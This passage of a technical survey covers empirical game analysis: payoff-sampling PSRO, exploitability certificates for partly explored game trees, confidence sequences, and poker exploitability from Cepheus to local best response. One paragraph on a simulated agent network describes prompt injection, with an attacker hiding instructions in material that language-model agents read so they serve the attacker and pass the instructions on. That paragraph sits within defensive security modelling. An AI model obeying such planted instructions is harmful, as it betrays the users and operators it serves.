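The first test uses two games in which each player has 21 policies and the true payoff table is known. In one game, each policy has a random hidden quality, and each payoff is a product of numbers that depend on the two policies' qualities. The other is Colonel Blotto, in which each player has 21 possible ways to distribute five soldiers over three battlefields.

PSRO ran for twelve rounds in each game, and each player's pool grew from three to fourteen policies. In each round, a method could simulate 5% of the current payoff table, with four runs per pair. Lanier and colleagues then took the larger of the two players' deviation gains over all 21 policies. The table shows averages over sixteen repetitions.

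| Method | Hidden-quality game | Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random pairs, without a learned model | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Global and progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| All pairs | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

Minimum-regret-first search is the main older alternative to RWPS. As Wellman and colleagues explain, it records the largest gain found so far from deviating from each pair of policies, then tests a deviation from the pair with the smallest such gain. RWPS did significantly better in both games. In the hidden-quality game, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of simulating all pairs, with a third as much simulation, but in Blotto simulating all pairs was clearly better.

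The hidden-quality game suits RWPS particularly well because the descriptions given to its networks contain the hidden qualities, and the payoffs follow a simple pattern that a small model can learn. When Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers in a separate test with five repetitions, the exploitability of RWPS rose from 0.045 to 0.060, slightly above the 0.053 of minimum-regret-first search. They also found that minimum-regret-first search does better at low budgets on a fixed pool, where RWPS has no earlier rounds to learn from.

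Progressive sampling did badly because the budget was too small for it to remove any payoff from its list. In another test, with only four repetitions, Lanier and colleagues raised the budget to enough to simulate the full table a hundred times. Two progressive methods then reached 0.003 to 0.005 in the hidden-quality game and 0.013 to 0.017 in Blotto, about the same as RWPS.

### Results on two network simulators

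*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates an attacker that takes over machines in a network and a defender that sees only part of what happens. The newer Agentic Network Security Game replaces the machines with agents built on language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, or triggers a malicious tool, so that the agent pursues the attacker's goals. A compromised agent may still complete its normal task, and it can pass the instructions on to other agents. The defender can audit an agent, prompt it again, reset it or cut it off. The attacker cannot see resets, so it has to probe to find out which agents it still controls.

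Here Lanier and colleagues used small fixed pools of policies. On CyGym each player had six policies, and the payoffs of 25 policy pairs were already known, which left 11 to simulate. On the agent network each player had seven policies, with 36 known pairs and 13 missing ones. In both, RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating a single pair. On CyGym, random sampling and minimum-regret-first search had to simulate most of the missing pairs to do as well.

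All methods started with the same known payoffs, but only RWPS used them to predict the remaining payoffs. On CyGym, a version of RWPS that chose pairs at random did almost as well, so prediction accounts for most of the advantage there. On the agent network, the random version needed four pairs, which suggests that choosing pairs by score helped. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all methods that simulated any pairs did about equally well, because the differences between policies were smaller than the noise.

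Exploitability in these tests measures only deviations within the pools. A value of zero means that an attacker could not gain by switching to any of the other five policies on CyGym, or any of the other six on the agent network. These gains are calculated from simulated tables, and the reference table for CyGym averages only 16 runs per pair. The tests do not include a new attacker trained against the finished defence.

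A small ε would also protect the defender less than it may seem, because these games are general-sum and exploitability limits only what the attacker can gain by changing strategy. Lanier and colleagues describe the defender's equilibrium strategy as one that no attacker can exploit by more than the exploitability, but this does not limit the defender's losses. For example, an attacker might value stolen data and destroyed machines equally, while destruction harms the defender far more. Switching from theft to destruction would then gain the attacker nothing, so the defender could suffer badly even if ε were zero.

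### Policies outside the pool

Wellman and colleagues list three differences between an empirical game and the situation it represents. The payoffs are noisy, the pool contains only some of the possible policies, and the simulator is only an approximation. Lanier and colleagues use the 2τ bound and its refinements to deal with noise in the payoffs.

Leaving a strategy out of the pools can hide a large gain, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If the pools contain only rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper against paper, and neither player can gain by switching to rock. But even if the payoff table is exact, with a τ of zero, either player could gain 1, the largest payoff in the game, by switching to scissors.

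PSRO is meant to find policies missing from the payoff table by training against the current mixture. The loop continues if training finds scissors, but otherwise it stops with an apparent ε of 0 and a true ε of 1. Estimating the table's payoffs more accurately does not help, because scissors is not in the table.

A network game has far more policies for a pool to miss than a game with three actions does. A defender that chooses among four responses in each of 1,000 distinguishable situations has $4^{1000}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{602}$, and a pool of seven includes almost none of them. Most of the others may be useless, but the table doesn't show that all of them are. Researchers can measure what PSRO has missed in benchmark games small enough to compute exact best responses, and for some larger games they can prove bounds on the unexplored parts. Lanier and colleagues do neither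 for the two network games.

### Differences between the simulator and the network

Suppose a simulator assumes that resetting a machine always removes an intruder. In the simulator, a defence based on resets has a payoff of 0.80, and one based on isolating machines has a payoff of 0.70. On the real network, the intruder survives one reset in five, and the defender then gets nothing. The true payoff of the reset defence is therefore 0.64, and the defender could gain 0.06 by switching to isolation, which still has a payoff of 0.70. Running the simulator more times would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of 0.80 more precise.

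Lanier and colleagues note that their bound applies to payoff errors from any source, including a misspecified model, though they do not study this case. If the simulator's expected payoffs are known to differ from the real ones by at most μ for every pair of policies, an equilibrium of the estimated table is a $2(\tau+\mu)$-equilibrium of the real game restricted to the same policies. Running more simulations reduces τ but not μ.

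Estimating μ requires data from real networks. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 18,400 independent attacks for measuring even one payoff to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Some differences between the simulator and a real network do not appear as payoff errors. In the agent network, the attacker can subvert an agent only in the ways built into the simulator. If a real attacker finds another way, it will be missing from every payoff table built with this simulator.

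A faster simulator can make a certificate tighter but less relevant to a real network. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster would complete the 153 million runs in under two days instead of almost five years. But Lanier and colleagues warn that fast simulators usually leave out details of machines, processes and network traffic, which may be the details an attacker would exploit. They therefore keep the slow simulator and call it less often.

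Estimating payoffs from records of real encounters would avoid the simulator but introduce another bias, since some pairs of policies rarely or never meet. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for logged human judgements of AI agents. It shows that when the logs cover only selected comparisons, a straightforward estimate of the payoff table can be biased, and that the error carries over directly to the equilibrium.

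## Certificates for games that are only partly explored

The game tree can limit what an agent might gain from a policy outside the pool, which a payoff table cannot do. The tree contains every point at which a deviator could leave the explored part. If the payoffs beyond such a point lie within a known range, the deviator can get no more than the top of that range. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) use this fact in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* to build certificates that cover every possible deviation without exploring the whole tree.

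### Two payoffs for every unexplored branch

A game tree starts at a root and branches wherever a player or chance makes a move. Zhang and Sandholm keep only the part of the tree around the root, which they call a *trunk*. Where the trunk ends before the game does, they replace the rest of the game with a lower bound α and an upper bound β on the payoff. In poker, for example, α can be the loss of all the chips a player brought to the table.

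In a two-player zero-sum game, with payoffs counted for player 1, the trunk defines two complete games. Every unexplored branch has payoff α in the α-game and β in the β-game. Let $v_\alpha$ and $v_\beta$ be the values of these games. The *pessimistic equilibrium* pairs player 1's equilibrium policy from the α-game with player 2's from the β-game, since a high payoff to player 1 is bad for player 2.

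In the full game, player 1's policy earns at least $v_\alpha$ against any opponent, because no true payoff lies below α. By the same reasoning, player 2's policy holds any opponent to at most $v_\beta$. The two deviation gains therefore satisfy

$$g_1(\pi) + g_2(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2') \le v_\beta - v_\alpha.$$

The players may do anything at all in the unexplored branches, because α and β hold there for every way of playing.

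For general-sum games, the certificate compares an upper bound on the payoff from each agent's best deviation with a lower bound on the agent's current payoff. Checking a given joint policy takes one pass through the trunk per agent. Finding a joint policy that passes remains hard, because the hardness results for general-sum games still apply.

### A small example

Suppose player 1 chooses up or down, and player 2 chooses left or right without seeing that choice. Three of the four outcomes end the game. The fourth, down and right, leads to an unexplored branch where player 1's payoff will be between 1 and 3.

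| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | between 1 and 3 |

If the last entry is $d$, player 1's equilibrium policy plays up with probability $d/(1+d)$, player 2's plays left with the same probability, and the value is $d/(1+d)$. The α-game has $d = 1$ and a value of 0.5, and player 1 mixes evenly. The β-game has $d = 3$ and a value of 0.75, and player 2 plays left three quarters of the time. The certificate is

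$$0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25.$$

If expanding the branch reveals a fair coin toss that pays 1 or 3, the entry becomes 2 in both games. Both games then have a value of 2/3, and the certificate falls to 0. Each player uses its first action two thirds of the time.

We can also check the earlier policies now that we know the full game. Player 1 can get 0.75 against player 2's policy by always playing up, and player 2 can hold player 1's policy to 0.5 by always playing left. The two policies give player 1 a payoff of 0.625 when played against each other, so each player could gain 0.125 by switching. The certificate of 0.25 was equal to the sum of the two gains and twice either player's gain.

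Some branches never need exploring. Suppose player 1 has a third action that leads to a subtree with a billion nodes, where it can get at most 0.5. It already gets 2/3 without this action, so the certificate remains 0 even if the subtree is left entirely unexplored. Chess programs skip moves for the same reason in alpha-beta search, a standard method for games without hidden information.

### Choosing what to expand

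To decide which branches to expand, Zhang and Sandholm swap the two games, taking player 1's policy from the β-game and player 2's from the α-game. Each policy is then computed as if the unexplored branches will turn out as well as possible for its player. The algorithm expands every unexplored branch that these optimistic policies reach with positive probability, solves both games again, and repeats. In the example, the optimistic policies play down and right with probability 1/4 × 1/2, so the algorithm expands that branch. The algorithm stops when the policies reach no unexplored branch, and the certificate is then 0. A designer who accepts a positive ε can stop as soon as $v_\beta - v_\alpha$ is small enough.

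The experiments ran until the certificate's bound on exploitability reached 0, so the true exploitability is also 0, up to the solver's numerical precision. The main test game was Goofspiel, in which two players bid numbered cards for a series of prizes. In the standard version, the players learn who won each prize but not what their opponent bid. In Leduc poker, the players could raise any number of times. The last column gives the size of the certificate after removing nodes that proved unnecessary.

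| Game | Nodes in the game | Nodes in the trunk | Share | Share after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, all bids visible | 2,006,323 | 21,948 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 266,756 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, hidden bids, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 1,854,858 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Search game | 234,705 | 13,682 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
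| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 (up to 12 raises in a row) | 337,312 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Hidden bids make the share of the tree that must be explored twelve times as large, and random prizes increase it further. The share falls as games grow, though. With hidden bids and a fixed order of prizes, it was 27.5% for four cards, 20.5% for five and 13.3% for six. But the paper's phrase "a vanishingly small portion" of the game fits the version with visible bids much better than the others.

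The Leduc result is the most striking, because a game with unlimited raises has infinitely many nodes and unbounded payoffs. The algorithm found an exact equilibrium of this infinite game without expanding any node with more than 12 consecutive raises. An infinite upper bound on a branch does no harm as long as the player who would lose can avoid that branch.

### Games that have no small certificate

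In a game without hidden information, a policy needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. An exact certificate therefore needs only about $\sqrt N$ of the $N$ nodes if players alternate, there are no chance moves and the tree is regular. One-shot games have approximate certificates of a similar size, because some approximate equilibria mix only a few actions. Zhang and Sandholm proved that some games between these two extremes do not have small certificates.

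Their counterexample is matching pennies played $T$ times, with $1/T$ points at stake in each round. Player 2 sees player 1's move after every round, but player 1 never sees player 2's. There are four outcomes per round, so the game has $N = 4^T$ possible endings. The theorem states that every ε-certificate has at least the order of

$$N^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$$

nodes, where $O(\varepsilon)$ stands for at most a constant times ε.

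Player 2 watches player 1 and would exploit any pattern, so player 1 has to choose almost uniformly among all $2^T$ sequences of moves. The certificate must also cover a deviation in which player 2 chooses every move by a coin toss. All $4^T$ histories are then about equally likely, so a trunk that contains few of them will usually miss the one that occurs. Play leaves such a trunk with many rounds left, when the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

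The obvious certificate, whose trunk stops $r$ rounds before the end everywhere, is almost as good as any. The bounds at the trunk's edge are $r/T$ apart, and so are the values of the two games. For 100 rounds and an ε of 0.05, the trunk can omit the last five rounds. This reduces the number of endings from about $10^{60}$ to about $10^{57}$, which doesn't help in practice. The game is easy to solve, since tossing a coin in every round is an exact equilibrium, but proving this to somebody who knows only the payoff bounds of the unexplored branches takes this many nodes.

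The algorithm may not find a small certificate even when one exists. Suppose player 1 enters a password of $n$ bits and wins if it is correct, while player 2 decides the result if it is wrong. The path to the correct password is a certificate with about $n$ nodes, but an algorithm that can only learn the game by exploring it may have to try nearly all $2^n$ passwords first. For 40 bits, it may need about a trillion attempts to find a certificate with about 40 nodes. Even when the whole tree is available, finding the smallest certificate is NP-hard, even approximately.

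### Unknown chance probabilities

The algorithm above can jump to any node of the tree, and the experiments assumed that all chance probabilities were known. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020), a referee asked how common such access is. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) drops both assumptions. Its simulator only plays complete games from the start, and the algorithm must estimate chance probabilities from what it observes.

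They use the observed frequencies as estimates and widen the payoff bounds at each chance node $h$ to allow for error. The upper bound rises, and the lower bound falls, by $\rho(h)$ times the range of payoffs that can follow. After $t$ playthroughs, $t_h$ of which reached the node,

$$\rho(h) = \sqrt{\frac{|A_h|\ln 2 + \ln(t^2 C n)}{2t_h}},$$

where $|A_h|$ is the number of outcomes at the node, $C$ the number of chance nodes in the trunk and $n$ the number of players. This is Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all sets of outcomes, all chance nodes and all players. According to the theorem, the resulting bounds are all correct at time $t$ with probability at least $1 - 2/t^2$.

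In the small example, suppose nobody knows the coin is fair, and that 500 of 4,500 playthroughs have reached the toss, with exactly half of those paying 3. Then ρ is about 0.137, and the payoff of the branch lies between 1.73 and 2.27. The values of the two games are 0.633 and 0.695, so the certificate is their difference, 0.062.

The proof has a gap, since it applies Hoeffding's inequality as if $t_h$ were fixed in advance. In fact $t_h$ depends on the data, because the algorithm decides where to explore partly from earlier results at the same node. Replacing $t^2$ with $t^3$ in the formula accounts for a union bound over all possible values of $t_h$. In the example, this raises the certificate to 0.074.

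### Stopping when the certificate is good enough

A designer would like to compute the certificate repeatedly and stop once it is small enough. An ordinary confidence interval does not allow this because, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains, its guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen before seeing any data. Each look at the data is another chance for the interval to be wrong, and a designer who stops at the first favourable result is more likely to stop when it is.

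A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however long sampling continues. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives general methods for constructing them. The interval at which the designer stops therefore contains the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever the reason for stopping.

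A simple way to build one is to divide the failure probability $\delta$ among the sample sizes. If the interval after $m$ samples may fail with probability $\delta/(m(m+1))$, these probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all $m$. For a payoff between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.033 after 10,000 samples, compared with 0.014 for an interval that only has to hold at that sample size. The methods of Howard and colleagues include margins that shrink faster than those from this simple division.

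Zhang and Sandholm use the term slightly differently, since their theorem concerns one time $t$ at a time. Adding up the failure probabilities from the first playthrough onwards gives about 3.3, which guarantees nothing. But from the 1,000th playthrough onwards, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=1000}^{\infty}\frac{2}{t^2} \approx 0.002.$$

A designer who ignores all certificates before that point can therefore stop at any later time and rely on the result with 99.8% confidence.

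The certificate shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$, and a matching lower bound shows that no method with this kind of guarantee can do better in general. The constants can be so large that, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and a trunk with 1,000 two-way chance nodes, the worst-case formula gives about 47 billion playthroughs for a certificate of 0.1. The certificate computed from an actual run is usually much smaller than the worst-case value.

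Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on four-card Goofspiel with random prizes, which has 54,421 nodes, and on a version of Leduc poker with 166,366. In both games, all their certifying algorithms produced a nontrivial certificate in fewer playthroughs than the game has nodes. However, "nontrivial" only means below the full range of payoffs, which is 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc. They plot the certified and true gaps over time but do not state the final values.

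The formula for ρ roughly shows the distance between the two in Goofspiel. If each playthrough provides one observation of the first prize, then after 54,421 playthroughs the uncertainty about that draw alone adds 0.6 points to the certificate, even if the policies are in exact equilibrium. Reducing this contribution to 0.1 takes about 2.6 million playthroughs. A designer who knows that the prizes are shuffled fairly can enter the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from playthroughs.

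Solving two games exactly after every playthrough also takes a lot of computation. In the experiments, the algorithm solved them only once every 100 playthroughs. A second algorithm replaces the exact solutions with one step of no-regret learning per playthrough and still computes a valid certificate for the average policies. It also works in general-sum games, but there it certifies only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

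### Neural policies

The method therefore needs payoff bounds for every unexplored branch, a simulator that reveals the complete game state (including information hidden from players), and a trunk small enough to solve repeatedly. In principle, it can also be applied to neural networks, because a designer can query a trained network at each decision point in the trunk and compute the certificate for the policy it represents.

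Keeping the trunk small is difficult because a neural policy usually gives every action some probability, so play can reach almost every branch. Suppose a network assigns a total of 1% to actions outside the trunk at each of its ten moves. Play then has up to a $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, chance of leaving the trunk through one of these actions. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and nothing more is known about the branches outside the trunk, those branches can add almost 0.1 to the certificate. Setting the small probabilities to zero would help, but the certificate would then apply to the altered policy. Zhang and Sandholm left open how to find the smallest trunk that certifies a given joint policy.

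No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have extended partial-tree certificates to neural policies. Some recent methods combine learning with an exact check, but the check covers the whole game. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to suggest promising actions in one-shot inspection games with up to 9,880 actions per player. It then certifies the solution by computing best responses over all the actions, so a bad suggestion slows the computation but cannot make the certificate false.

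In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) use confidence sequences to detect an opponent's habits in small poker and dice games. Before their agent plays a policy that exploits those habits, it computes a best response to the policy over the full tree and rejects the policy if it could lose more than a set budget. Errors in the opponent model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its worst-case loss above the budget. With the same model, a simpler method that mixed in a full best response had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's.

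*Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games* (2026) proves an ε-Nash bound for neural networks in games where the players steer a system in continuous time. The bound depends on how far the networks are from satisfying the equations of the game and how far each player's control is from the best one. It doesn't require a game tree, but it assumes that both errors are bounded everywhere, which a low training error at sampled points would not establish.

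Zhang and Sandholm's later work on a much larger game provides no certificate. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Obscuro also grows a partial tree and solves it repeatedly, but at the edge of the tree it uses a single estimate from the chess engine Stockfish, whose neural network evaluates positions as if both players could see the whole board. The estimate may be too high or too low by an unknown amount, so the solution implies no bound on exploitability. The program also discards parts of the tree that could matter in theory. It won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player, which is good evidence of strength but doesn't show how much an opponent trained specifically against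 it could win.

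## Poker, where exploitability can be computed or bounded

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is small enough for researchers to compute a program's exploitability exactly, meaning how much a perfect opponent could win from it. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues presented Cepheus, a program with a near-equilibrium policy for the full game, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. For larger forms of poker, researchers can compute only lower bounds on exploitability, and with six players a low exploitability would mean much less.

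Each hand starts with two forced bets, the *big blind* from one player and half as much from the other, and the players swap seats after every hand. Researchers state results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds immediately loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, or 750 per hand on average. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player.

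### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Limit hold'em has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information states, and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with that figure. Even Leduc hold'em, a six-card toy game with only 288 information states, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic policies. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) plays the game against itself and keeps one running total, called a regret, for every action in every information state, so it never has to list the policies. Each iteration has three steps.

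1. For each information state $I$ and action $a$, compute the *counterfactual value* $v(I,a)$. This is the player's expected payoff from taking $a$ and then following its current policy, summed over all the hidden situations it might be in. Each situation counts in proportion to the probability that chance and the opponent bring it about. The player's own probability of getting there is left out, so the player also learns how to act in places it currently avoids.
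2. Add $v(I,a) - v(I)$ to the running total $R(I,a)$, where $v(I)$ is the average of the actions' values under the current policy.
3. In the next iteration, choose each action with probability proportional to its total if the total is positive, and never otherwise. If no total is positive, choose uniformly.

Kuhn poker, which has three cards, shows how this works. Both players put in one chip and receive a card. Suppose player 1 has the queen and passes, and player 2, who currently bets with every card, bets one more chip. The deals queen-jack and queen-king each have probability 1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its counterfactual value is 0. Folding loses 1 either way, so its value is −1/3. If player 1 currently calls half the time, the average is −1/6. Calling gains a regret of 1/6 and folding gets −1/6, and in the next iteration player 1 always calls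 with a queen. Bluffing with a jack then loses more chips on average, so player 2 does it less. In equilibrium, player 2 bluffs with a third of its jacks, and calling and folding with the queen have the same value.

The method works because the local totals limit the player's regret for the game as a whole:

$$R_i \le \sum_I \max\Big(0, \max_a R(I,a)\Big).$$

If every local total grows more slowly than the number of iterations, so does their sum. The players' average policies then approach equilibrium, by the same argument as for other no-regret methods.

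Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero. In ordinary CFR, an action with a total of −100 that starts gaining 1 per iteration stays unused for a hundred iterations, whereas in CFR+ the player tries it again at once. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proves a regret bound for this rule. The computation ran on 200 machines for 68.5 days and completed 1,579 iterations. Without compression, the policy and the regrets would have filled 262 terabytes.

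Bowling and colleagues kept the policies from the last iteration, although the convergence guarantee covers the average. They also computed an average, which was more exploitable. The general worst-case bound would not have shown that either was close to equilibrium, because it adds a term for every information state and, after so few iterations, is far larger than any possible loss. The evidence that Cepheus is close to equilibrium comes from a separate calculation that works for any policy, however it was found.

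### An exact best response over the full game

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues developed this calculation in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011). Limit hold'em has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states, so visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states per second. They reduced the work in four ways.

- They follow only the public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards. At each public state they handle all of a player's possible private hands (up to 1,326) together, so they need to look up the opponent's probabilities only once. They estimate that this made the calculation 110 times faster.
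- When a hand ends, they sort the private hands by strength. The value of a hand depends only on the total probability of the opposing hands that are weaker, equal or stronger, and these totals are easy to update from one hand to the next. A correction accounts for cards that both players cannot hold at once. This made the calculation 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.
- Suits are interchangeable until the cards distinguish them, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.
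- The remaining tree splits into 24,570 independent parts. On 72 processors, the whole calculation takes just over a day.

These steps are all exact, so they give the true exploitability up to rounding error. The result has no probability of failure and none of the looseness of a bound certified from a partly explored game tree.

Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. This is half the sum of the two seats' deviation gains, so the ε of the joint policy lies between 0.986 and 1.97 mbb. The same calculation bounds the value of the game, showing that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb on average when both sides play an equilibrium.

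### When a game counts as "essentially solved"

An exploitability of 0.986 mbb is not zero, so Bowling and colleagues needed a reason to call the game solved. They asked whether a human opponent could ever notice the difference. Imagine somebody who knows the perfect counter-policy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes

$$200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70 = 61{,}320{,}000 \text{ hands}.$$

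The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The average over a lifetime therefore has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}$, or 0.00064 big blinds. A normally distributed average falls more than 1.64 standard errors below its expected value one time in twenty, so the smallest edge that would show up as a profit 95% of the time is

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds},$$

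or 1.05 mbb. They rounded the threshold to 1, and Cepheus is just below it. On average, its perfect opponent would finish the 70 years about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but with a standard deviation of 39,000. The opponent would still have about a 6% chance of finishing behind.

This is a sensible way to choose ε because it starts from what a deviator could notice, but the result depends heavily on who the deviator is. A program that plays 1,000 hands per second plays a human lifetime of poker in 17 hours. After 71 days it has played a hundred times as many hands and can detect an edge of about 0.1 mbb, a tenth of Cepheus's exploitability. A designer who expects software opponents would need a much smaller ε to make the same argument.

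### Equilibria of a simplified game

Before Cepheus, the full game was too large to solve, so competitors in the Annual Computer Poker Competition solved a smaller one. A *card abstraction* groups hands of similar strength, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. A *betting abstraction* allows only a few bet sizes. The program computes an approximate equilibrium of the abstract game and uses it in the real one. The equilibrium guarantee applies only to the abstract game, but competitors expected finer abstractions to produce less exploitable programs.

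Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this in Leduc hold'em, where they could compute exploitability exactly. They abstracted each player's view of the cards separately and measured the exploitability of the first player's policy. Except under "everything", players know only whether the shared card matches their own. Exploitability is given in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

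| What the player can distinguish | What its opponent can distinguish | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 0 |
| Jack, queen, king | Everything | 55.2 |
| King or not | Everything | 69.0 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219.3 |
| King or not | King or not | 272.2 |
| Jack, queen, king | Jack, queen, king | 359.9 |
| Everything | Jack, queen, king | 491.0 |
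| No private cards | No private cards | 755.8 |

If both players can tell jacks from queens, the first player's policy is more exploitable than if neither can (359.9 against 272.2). Giving the first player complete information raises this further, to 491.0. A player that cannot see its own card before the shared card arrives is less than half as exploitable, provided it trained against an opponent with complete information. Adding a betting option also raised exploitability in a no-limit version of Leduc, from 238.0 when both players could bet only all their chips to 373.3 when they could also bet the size of the pot.

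They explain the effect with a small zero-sum game. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should play B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an expected payoff of 5.33. Suppose an abstraction leaves only B and c. The row player must then play B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If a finer abstraction adds A, the row player switches to it, because A earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. But A earns 0 in the full game if the column player chooses d. Adding A lets the row player exploit an opponent that is weak only because the abstraction omits d, its best reply to A.

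Adding actions for the opponent can do harm too. If the column player has only a and b, every policy that plays B at least 5/8 of the time is an equilibrium policy for the row player, and each of them earns at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c leaves a single equilibrium, in which the row player plays B with probability 6/11, and that policy earns only 3.27 against d.

Refining a player's abstraction is guaranteed not to increase exploitability only when the opponent's side is not abstracted at all. Solving such a game finds the policy with the best worst case among those the player can represent. A finer abstraction lets the player represent more policies, so the best worst case cannot get worse. The first four rows of the table follow this rule. However, when the full game is too large to solve, a game with only one side abstracted usually is too.

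### Close matches between very different programs

Waugh and colleagues expected such reversals to be common in larger poker games too. When Johanson and colleagues could finally compute exploitability in limit hold'em, they found little sign of them. With each of the four ways of grouping cards they tried, policies became less exploitable as the abstraction grew. A finer abstraction is not guaranteed to lower exploitability, but in this game it usually did.

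They did find a form of overfitting. As CFR ran longer on an abstract game, the policy kept getting closer to that game's equilibrium, but its exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Deliberately distorting the abstract game also reduced exploitability in some cases. One policy trained with 7% added to the payoff for every win had an exploitability of 227 mbb, compared with 235 mbb for the undistorted equilibrium of the same abstraction.

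Competition results had been almost no guide to exploitability. In the 2010 competition, the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat PULPO by 9 mbb and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean by 3. PULPO's exploitability was 399 mbb, Rockhopper's was 300, and Hyperborean's was 135.

In an extended version of the Cepheus paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) pitted older programs against Cepheus for one million pairs of hands each. In each pair, the programs swap seats and replay the same cards, which removes some of the luck. All figures are in mbb.

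| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 program did better than its predecessor against Cepheus, a near-perfect player, but was much more exploitable, so it would have looked like progress if judged by those matches alone. Its developers had solved the abstract game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer abstraction but gave no guarantee on exploitability.

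CFR-BR used the same abstract game as Hyperborean 2011, but searched for the abstract policy with the lowest exploitability in the full game rather than for an equilibrium of the abstract game. The resulting policy was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean's. Much of the 2011 program's exploitability therefore came from computing its policy against an opponent limited to the same coarse card abstraction.

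### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and an exact best response is infeasible to compute. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) looks for weaknesses in poker programs with a simple opponent called *local best response* (LBR), which needs access to the tested program's policy but no training.

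LBR keeps a probability for each private hand the program might hold. After every action by the program, LBR multiplies each probability by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the program raises 80% of the time with each strong hand and 10% of the time with each weak one, a raise multiplies the odds of any strong hand relative to any weak one by eight.

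To choose its own action, LBR assumes that nobody will bet again after its move. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, and $w$ the probability of winning if both players stay in. Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth

$$wP - (1-w)c.$$

For a raise of $a$, LBR also works out the probability $f$ that the program folds, and its own chance $w'$ of beating the hands that do not fold. The raise is worth

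$$fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

With a pot of 12, a cost of 4 to call and a 40% chance of winning, calling is worth 2.4. If a raise of 12 makes the program fold half the time, and LBR has a 25% chance of winning when the program doesn't fold, raising is worth $6 - 3 = 3$, so LBR raises.

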